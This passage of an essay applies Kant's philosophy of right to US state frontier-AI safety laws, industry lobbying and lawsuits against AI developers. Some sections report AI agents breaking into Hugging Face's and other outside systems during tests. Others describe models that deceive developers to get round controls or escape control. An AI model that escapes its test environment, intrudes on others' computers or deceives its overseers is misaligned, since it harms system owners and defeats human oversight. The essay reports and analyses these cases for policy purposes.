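| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
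| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Large developers operate nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

### The published framework

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds any. This requirement addresses the hindrance to freedom in the 1% example, where a company gambles with other people's lives on terms it alone has chosen.

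The laws do little about those terms, since they require developers to cover certain topics but leave the content to them. A company could announce that it accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone, keep to that policy, and comply with these statutes. It could also loosen the policy later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A framework that each developer writes for itself is therefore open to Ripstein's objection to letting one side set the standard of reasonable care.

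Still, a published promise that a court can enforce is better than a private intention. Legislators may also not know enough yet to write their own standard, and they won't learn much if companies keep their methods secret. So the framework makes most sense as a first step toward a public standard rather than a substitute for one.

The laws also forbid developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition is awkward for a Kantian because Kant holds that merely telling people something untrue doesn't wrong them, since they can decide for themselves whether to believe it (6:238). He does make an exception for lies that deprive someone of a right. A false safety report misleads the officials who have to judge the danger for everyone, so it is closer to lying to a court than to casual boasting.

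The framework duty applies to every developer on the same terms, since no statute names a company and the same two thresholds apply to all. But the revenue threshold is a poor measure of the danger. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train an enormous model and owe no framework. California's legislature acknowledges in the act's opening findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to legislate further. Sparing small firms the paperwork is a sensible reason for the threshold, but it is unrelated to the risk their models pose to people's lives.

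The state attorney general may sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and a court decides whether the developer did so. Nobody else may sue under these acts, not even a rival with proof of the breach.

### The incident report

Developers must tell the state about any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
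- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The deadlines matter because a report on one incident might help to prevent the next. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after the date by which its security team had recorded the breach. That is nearly twice California's limit and almost ten times New York's.

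However, the Medicare breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wasn't one either, unless the agents' escape counts as deceiving OpenAI under the fourth heading, which is debatable. Both were wrongs by Kant's test, but the definition probably excludes them because it classifies incidents mostly by how much harm they do, an approach that fits Mill's view better than Kant's.

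The gap is less serious than it looks, because hacking is already a crime, victims can already sue, and the new acts leave those remedies in place. A regulator might also reasonably prefer not to receive reports of incidents as minor as a stray test file.

The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report. For smaller developers, the duty has no penalty behind it and in practice looks rather like a duty of virtue.

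The developer is the first to judge whether an incident has happened. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to make that belief reasonable, so a company can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. This small difference in drafting replaces the developer's own judgement with a standard that a court can apply. A state office then reviews the report. In California this is the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports on to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a halt.

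Members of the public may report incidents as well. A careful developer that learns of a rival's accident can therefore lawfully report it, even if it thinks the state acts too slowly.

### The independent audit

From 2028, every large developer operating in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the notable difference from the California and New York laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

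An audit is meant to keep developers from being the only judges of their own conduct, the defect Kant found in the state of nature. It does not by itself stop any hindrance to freedom. Anthropic's first interpretation of its break-ins was too lenient toward its models even though the company was trying to be candid, which shows why an outsider could help.

Even with the independence rules, the audit has limits. The developer picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also checks whether the developer has a framework and follows it, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

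A Kantian might worry that Illinois has handed a public task to a private firm. A lawyer would naturally reply that this worry probably doesn't go far, because the auditor's report binds nobody.

 The attorney general still has to sue over any breach the auditor finds, and a court still has to decide.

### What a $1 million fine can do

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

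Ripstein holds that public enforcement secures rights partly by taking away the point of violating them. Suppose a developer at the threshold has promised a month of further tests before each release, and the delay would cost it 5% of that month's revenue of about $42 million, or about $2.1 million. Breaking the promise would cost at most $1 million the first time, even if the company were certain to be caught. In New York or Illinois a second breach could cost $3 million, which is more than the delay would. In California the maximum stays at $1 million per violation, although one episode might involve several violations.

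The higher fines in earlier drafts would have changed the result. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million. A California State Assembly analysis, which lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, shows the same cut in that bill, from $10 million to $1 million. A $10 million fine is 2% of revenue at the threshold and nearly five times the cost of the delay in the example.

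New York's registration rule has the same weakness. It resembles a licensing requirement, because no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

In the laws' defence, filing a document late is a minor offence, and a heavy fine for it would be hard to justify. Companies also fear bad publicity and lawsuits more than these fines. But Kant wanted people's security to rest on public power, and a company's concern for its reputation is a private motive that may not last. By Ripstein's standard, the fines are too small wherever breaking a framework would put lives at risk. They apply equally to all large developers, so they burden the richest least. The attorney general has to recover them in court, while the state office itself imposes New York's daily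 penalty after notice and a hearing.

### Regulating before anyone has been wronged

A libertarian reader of Kant can object to all of this. The argument at 6:231 permits force against a hindrance to freedom, but a company that forgets to publish a framework has hindered nobody, and its model may be safe. Kant also counts being "beyond reproach" as part of innate right, since a person who has done nothing affecting others' rights has wronged no one (6:238). On this reading, the state may punish a developer that injures people and stop one that is about to, but it hinders freedom itself if it fines a harmless developer for not publishing a document.

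The reply begins with the state's power to define rights. Ripstein points out in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that some rights are too vague to guide anyone until a public authority makes them specific. It is obvious what it means to control an apple in one's hand, but control of a field could mean several conflicting things, so the legal system must choose one. Due care with a frontier model is much more like control of a field. The right not to be killed by carelessness has no clear boundary until somebody with authority settles what care requires.

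The objector may accept that and still ask why developers should have to file anything. Ripstein's remarks on property are useful again here, because he allows the state to impose conditions on recording acquisitions. Someone who fails to register a field steals nothing from the neighbours, but a system of landholding that nobody can check gives them little security. Safety measures that nobody outside the company can see likewise give others little security.

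Kant gives the state a right of inspection (6:325). An association that could affect the public welfare may not conceal itself, and must disclose its constitution if the police ask. He was thinking of secret political and religious societies, and he added that the police may search a private home only in an emergency, with approval from a higher authority in each case. The passage supports disclosure duties for AI companies fairly well, but it doesn't let officials search company premises at will.

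Kantians have used 6:231 to defend rules for technology companies, mostly rules about phones and social media. They argue that the state may restrain some employers and app makers because they weaken people's capacity to set their own ends. One such restraint is the French law that makes larger employers negotiate over after-hours email. These writers concentrate on children, because a state that overrides adults' choices for their own good is acting as a parent. Their argument also assumes, disputably, that weakening someone's capacities can be a hindrance to freedom even when nobody touches their body or property.

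Regulating catastrophic risk is easier to justify on both counts. A disaster could kill people who have never used a chatbot, so the law isn't protecting users from themselves, and killing people plainly violates their right to their own bodies. The reply to the libertarian therefore succeeds, but only for duties that help to define or secure a right.

### Federal attempts to override the states

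The federal government has tried several times to displace state AI laws. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that would also have voided existing laws. Opposition from social conservatives and advocates of states' rights defeated it, according to American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism*. The White House then issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

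In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

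According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law by late October 2026, and a separate Colorado law was being challenged in court. So as of early December, California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Kant's division of powers supports this view. The executive carries out general rules but doesn't make them, so a president who cancelled a statute by decree would be taking over the legislature's job. Suing to overturn the statute wouldn't do that, because a court would make the decision. Whether the White House may withhold broadband money depends on what Congress has authorised.

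Kant's principles would allow Congress to override the states, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. There is a Kantian case for a national statute, because a model trained in California could kill people in Ohio, who had no vote on how lenient California's law should be. A three-year freeze on state laws, with no federal duties to replace them, would be harder to defend because it would remove the public standard and leave each developer to set its own.

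### When such a law would be wrong

In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant proposes that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it (8:297). His example is a war tax. If the state taxes everyone in proportion, people can't call the tax unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary. But if the state taxes some landowners and spares others of the same class, the whole people could not agree to the tax.

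An AI law aimed at one disfavoured company would fail in the same way. This would be true even if that company were the most reckless, because the state could have written a rule against the reckless conduct and applied it to everyone. The United States Constitution similarly bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Leaving out the name wouldn't fix the problem, because a legislature could set thresholds for revenue and computing power that only one company met. A court would then have to ask whether those thresholds had any purpose besides catching that company. The $500 million threshold has faults, but it doesn't single out one company.

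Selective enforcement is a more likely abuse, because under all three laws a single elected official decides whom to sue for the main fines. Suppose three developers miss the same reporting deadline and the attorney general sues only the one whose chief executive criticised the governor. That company did break the law, so a court could correctly fine it without addressing the unfairness of singling it out.

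## Lobbying for such laws: whether a careful developer must seek coercion

Kant plainly allows a careful developer to ask legislators to use force against a reckless rival, even though the developer may not use force itself. He says less about whether anyone has a duty to ask, and most of his remarks on changing the law concern what subjects must not do. AI companies and their leaders have spent large sums trying to influence legislation and elections, and they haven't all wanted the same laws.

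### What the companies asked for

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California's legislators about the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed. Among other changes, it asked them to reduce the state's power to act before harm occurred. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions, and in August Dario Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill the same month, arguing that regulating frontier models was the federal government's job.

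Anthropic endorsed the following year's bill, SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. Both companies expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it that December.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield AI companies from liability for mass casualties. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for it and called federal regulation essential, according to PPC Land. The bill required a public safety plan, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it took a markedly weak approach to liability and was unlikely to pass. In July Illinois's governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

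Both companies later asked for more. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 21 July that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

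Later that month, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In Kant's terms, a standard that binds only morally belongs to virtue. Nobody can enforce it, so signing it is no substitute for seeking a law.

### Lobbyists and election money

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. In the third quarter the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent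 $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Election spending was much larger. Most of it went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

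An associated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The table lists some of the main gifts from companies, their leaders and their staff. The figures come from Stan's articles, Anthropic's announcements and Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

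| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, technology investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each | By November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | July 2026 |
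| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Reported July 2026 |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | Over $200,000 (pledged) | July 2026 |

Anthropic gave $40 million, more than eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, but barred the recipient from using the money to elect candidates.

Whether OpenAI itself donated is disputed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists the company among donors who together gave over $180 million to political groups. Yet Lehane told CNN in February that OpenAI gave nothing to such groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). OpenAI also says that the Brockmans acted personally and that no outside group speaks for it. The Center may have grouped the company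 with its leaders.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of one of the state laws, the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) puts the two sides' total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

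### An argument for a duty to seek law

Kant never wrote that anyone must lobby, but someone could argue for it from premises close to his:

1. People who can't avoid affecting one another must live together under public law.
2. Where the law has a gap that leaves room for a grave wrong, their rightful condition is incomplete.
3. Those who are able to help close the gap must do so.
4. A careful frontier developer is able to help, so it must press for a law that would coerce reckless developers.

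Kant holds something very close to step 1. He writes that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and enter a rightful condition with one another (6:307). This is a duty of right, so they may force a holdout to join. The duty fits frontier AI unusually well, because nobody can move out of range of a model that might kill everyone. But an American developer is already in a rightful condition with others, so they may now force it only to obey the law.

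Step 2 is sound if "incomplete" doesn't mean "absent". A gap in the statutes doesn't put anyone back in the state of nature. But Kant does think existing states fall short. He says those in power are obliged to gradually and continually change how they govern until it fits the idea of an original contract among the whole people (6:340). The three state laws leave a serious gap of this kind, because each developer still writes its own safety standard.

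Step 3 is the weakest, because Kant assigns reform to the sovereign and not to the people (6:322). In the essay on theory and practice, he gives subjects "freedom of the pen", which he calls the only safeguard of the people's rights (8:304). They may say publicly where they think the ruler has wronged the commonwealth, but they should presume that he made a mistake rather than meant harm. Kant doesn't say that anyone has to use this freedom.

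Kant's reason for the liberty brings it closer to a duty. He says that a ruler who silenced the public would not learn of things he would change if he knew about them. Frontier developers have much of this knowledge, since they see test results and near misses long before any official does. If a developer watches its agents escape from a test and tells nobody, legislators will write the next law without knowing something they needed to know.

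Kant was also writing for the subjects of a Prussian king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the citizens in Kant's theory as co-legislators. Where people elect their legislators, some of the sovereign's responsibility for reform plausibly passes to the voters.

Even so, nobody could enforce a duty to seek a law. If a court ordered Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to argue for a licensing bill, he could comply by reading a statement he thought was false. Seeking a law sincerely means adopting an end, which nobody can be forced to do. Any such duty would therefore be a duty of virtue.

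Kant calls duties of this kind "wide" because they leave people latitude in how, and how much, to act. He adds that this latitude lets people limit one duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits what one does for neighbours in general, but doesn't permit exceptions (6:390). So a developer may testify rather than advertise, or lobby in Sacramento rather than Washington. A developer that does nothing year after year probably never adopted the end that the duty requires.

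That latitude covers election spending, which may not work. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan. Bores was more positive about the millions that the two sides spent on his race. He told The Intercept that they "really served to elevate the issue of AI", Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. A developer that doubts the value of such spending can decline it without neglecting any duty.

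### A company is not a citizen

The argument's last step treats a company as if it were one of Kant's co-legislators, but companies have no vote. (Kant also denied the vote to women and to people who depended on others for their living, so his list of citizens needs correcting in any case.)

Business ethicists disagree about whether companies should help to make policy. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, in *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (2007), want companies to take part in public deliberation, particularly where governments leave gaps. Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty reply in *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) that the public should hold companies to account, but companies that help to make policy end up holding others to account instead. They would leave policymaking to groups that represent citizens.

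Joseph Heath takes a more modest position in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), arguing that companies shouldn't oppose regulation that corrects market failures. Catastrophic risk from AI is such a failure, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Heath's rule therefore forbids a developer to oppose good regulation of that risk, but doesn't require the developer to campaign for it.

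Hussain and Moriarty are closest to Kant here, since a developer is one of the parties whose conduct needs judging. But they go too far if they would also exclude the developer's evidence. Giving evidence doesn't make a developer the judge, and the companies are often the only ones who have evidence about frontier AI. Testifying and handing over data are therefore easier to defend than drafting the bill.

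It is also unclear who would bear a duty of virtue. OpenAI's president funded one side while some of its employees pledged money to the other. Staff had already pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). If there is a duty to seek legislation, it falls on Brockman, Altman, Amodei and their employees as individuals, and each may weigh it differently.

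Kant's essay on enlightenment (1784) supports placing any duty to seek such laws on individuals. He contrasts a clergyman who preaches on behalf of his church with a scholar who addresses the reading public in his own name, and he claims full freedom only for the scholar (8:37–38). A paid lobbyist resembles the clergyman, while a researcher who publishes a signed essay on the dangers of her own field is the clearest example of someone using the freedom of the pen.

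### When a company wants the law for its rivals

A developer that asks for a law doesn't impose its own will on its rivals, because the legislature decides whether to pass it. This defence fails if the legislature simply does what the developer wants. Economists call that regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one company in it, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such regulatory capture is hard to spot. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they sold more on Sundays. An AI company can have both kinds of motive if it sincerely fears a catastrophe and would also profit from a rule that its smaller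 competitors can't afford to follow.

The news site Auton AI News raised this worry about the September accord. Large labs can absorb compliance costs that smaller rivals can't (Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*). The objection applies less to the three state laws, because most of their duties fall only on large developers.

Kant complained of a form of capture in Britain, where members of parliament who were supposed to check the ministers supported them in the hope of posts for themselves and their families (6:319–320). Private interests thus decided how members of a public legislature voted. Sledge describes a modern method that AI donors copied from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a super PAC builds up a huge fund, supports its allies and punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules.

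By Kant's standard, running advertisements to punish a candidate wrongs nobody. No candidate has a right to keep a seat in Congress, just as no company has a right to keep its customers, and merely telling voters something doesn't wrong them. The Campaign Legal Center argues that such money drowns out ordinary voters and wants to end unlimited election spending. Kant's theory gives this argument only limited support, because he demands equality before the law, which he thought compatible with great differences in wealth. But a legislator who votes out of fear of an $8 million campaign isn't judging on everyone's behalf, and a law passed that way has a weaker claim to express the omnilateral will.

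Mixed motives alone don't make a law unjust, since right concerns outward acts. If SB 53 is a good law, it is still a good law if Anthropic profits from it. Anyone testing for regulatory capture should therefore examine the rule a company wants and the plan it follows to get it, rather than guess whether the company is sincere.

### Would the company accept the rule for itself?

A company that wants a law should be willing to have it apply equally to itself. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it wrote that effective governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. Its later proposals, including independent evaluation and civil penalties, would also cover its own models, so it meets the standard on these points.

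In its July announcement, Anthropic also asks for tighter export controls on chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Those measures would hamper foreign competitors but barely burden Anthropic, so its willingness to share the burden can't justify them, though national security or the prevention of theft may.

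OpenAI's liability shield, SB 3444, exposes a flaw in the test. The bill would have treated developers alike, and any of them could gladly have accepted it, but people injured by a careless developer would have lost a claim for damages. Leading the Future's light national rulebook could pass the test in the same way. The test therefore has to include the people whose lives are at risk, not only competitors. Kant's test of whether a whole people could agree to a law (8:297) does include them. They might agree to limit liability in return for strict safety rules set in advance, but it is hard to see why they would give up damages for a plan that the developer writes itself.

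### Could the company state its aim openly?

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant argues that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, "is incompatible with publicity" (8:381). He reasons that if I can't announce my plan without provoking everyone to resist it, that is probably because it threatens everyone with injustice. A company would fail this test if it could win votes for a safety bill only by hiding its aim of bankrupting a competitor.

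Kant warns that a plan can pass the publicity test and still be wrong, because those with decisively superior power have no need to hide what they intend (8:384–385). Leading the Future has been open about wanting to override state laws. That counts somewhat in its favor, but a group with around $100 million at its launch could be open at little risk.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The routing fails Kant's test if it was meant to keep voters from learning who was paying, because the plan then depended on secrecy. It need not fail if it had some ordinary administrative purpose.

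Anthropic's first gift raises a subtler problem because the press misunderstood how the money could be used. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and other outlets made the same assumption. Anthropic had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law. The article argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

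A plan to let politicians believe that money existed when it didn't would fail once somebody announced it. Nothing published shows that Anthropic had such a plan, and silence about a misleading headline is easier to excuse than a false statement. Anthropic stated the restriction plainly in its July announcement, as it should have done in February.

On the other side, Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more than the first $25 million, but never announced this publicly. So for months candidates had reason to overestimate the money behind both networks.

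### What a developer must do, and whether it may keep racing

Kant's principles require little lobbying as a matter of right. A developer must obey existing laws, tell officials the truth when the law requires a report, and not bribe or threaten anyone to get the laws it wants. It may argue against a safety bill, even with poor arguments, because arguing takes nothing from anybody. It may also hire lobbyists and fund campaigns within the law, but it doesn't have to. The people who run it do have a duty of virtue to help close the gap in the law, and at a minimum they should give legislators the facts that only they have.

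A developer that asks for a law must also be ready to submit to it. People enter Kant's rightful condition together, and no one may subject the others to a judge while remaining exempt.

It is harder to say whether a developer may keep training more powerful models at full speed while it waits for the law. By the end of September Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call, according to Chen. All four led frontier AI companies.

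Lobbying doesn't make the training rightful. A driver who campaigns for a speed limit but drives at 100 miles an hour is as dangerous to pedestrians as any other driver at that speed. The usual answer is that if the developer stopped, someone less careful would take the lead, and the developer might also lose its influence over the law. That may be true, but it is an argument from consequences. If the training wrongs people, Kant would reject this excuse, just as he rejects the excuse of necessity.

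Kant's remarks on assurance offer a better defence for a developer that won't slow down, but it has some force only against rivals. If nobody has to accept one-sided terms, the developer might refuse to slow down while its rivals have promised nothing, since it doesn't owe them a head start. But most of the people in danger aren't rivals. A nurse in Ohio, for example, isn't training a model and threatens no developer, so she has no assurance to give. The developer still has a duty to her, even if other companies refuse to slow down.

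What the developer owes her depends on the dispute about risk. If Ripstein is right that careless conduct wrongs nobody until it injures someone, the developer may race, though it must answer for any injury. If people must be protected from extinction beforehand, which seems the stronger view, the developer may not run a risk that a whole people could never agree to, whatever its rivals do. No public authority has yet said where that threshold lies. Until one does, the developer has to rely on its own estimate, and it has an obvious interest in a low one.

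A reasonable check is for the developer to follow the law it wants as if it were already in force, at least where its own models are the danger. If it thinks governments should block models that fail a certain test, it should hold back any of its own that fail, even if a competitor is about to release a worse one. The general pace of the industry is different, because one company may change little by slowing down unless the others do too. A developer whose own models pass may keep competing while it presses for a common limit.

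## Lawsuits to stop developers: private plaintiffs before a public court

People who can't get a legislature to act can still go to court. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from building more capable models. State officials, a legal nonprofit and one of OpenAI's rivals have also sued frontier developers, mostly for narrower reasons. Kant doesn't object to lawsuits, since he wants people to take their disputes to court. But courts usually require a plaintiff to have already lost something, and no one has yet lost anything to a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

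### The suit to freeze frontier AI

The plaintiffs are a coalition of online safety and consumer groups: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which isn't only for competitors. It forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices, and California's courts take "unlawful" to cover breaches of almost any other law.

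The complaint names five practices as unlawful, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which do the same in turn;
- developing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
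- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to health, comfort or property that affects a whole community at once. Much of the case probably depends on this argument because, although hacking is already a crime, no California statute forbids a company from building a superintelligence.

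The plaintiffs are asking the judge for two bans, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would prohibit developing or deploying any system more capable than the defendants' best on the day of filing. The second would prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The first ban would apply even to a model that its developer could show to be safe. If it froze each company at its own level, it would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead on 12 November.

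Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological threats, and on the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence. These quotations help show that the companies knew of the danger and make it harder for them to call it fantasy. But an eleven-year-old remark about AI in general is weak evidence about a model in training now.

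A more useful passage comes from the documents for Anthropic's share sale. The company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Judges usually grant an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, only if money paid afterwards would be an inadequate remedy. Here a defendant has suggested that nobody could pay. (Lawyers put every danger they can think of into such documents, so the passage isn't a forecast.)

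The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant, and there still seems to have been no ruling by early December. AI users in Florida and California want roughly the opposite and are suing four of the same developers for agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

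The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, which had not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, also a lawyer in the November case, said it went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

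LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. It also cites a section of the Civil Code, in force since January, that bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI "autonomously caused the harm." Kant would approve, because he holds that things can't be responsible for what they do. But ruling out that defense doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI says the break-in was unintended and calls the suit "completely without merit." The Civil Code section also concerns harm to the plaintiff, but the servers belonged to Hugging Face, not LASST.

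LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to enter other people's computers knowingly and without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It would mostly repeat what the law already requires, but a judge could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same break-in on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

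OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Other developers' models did break into outside systems, but Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control and then missed or ignored weeks of warning signs. If he could prove the same about another developer and chose not to sue, OpenAI could fairly complain of unequal treatment, but it would still have to answer for its own conduct.

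Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters that after Florida's filing it paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can affect a developer's conduct before the court rules, though it doesn't prove that the filing caused the pause.

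### Musk v. OpenAI

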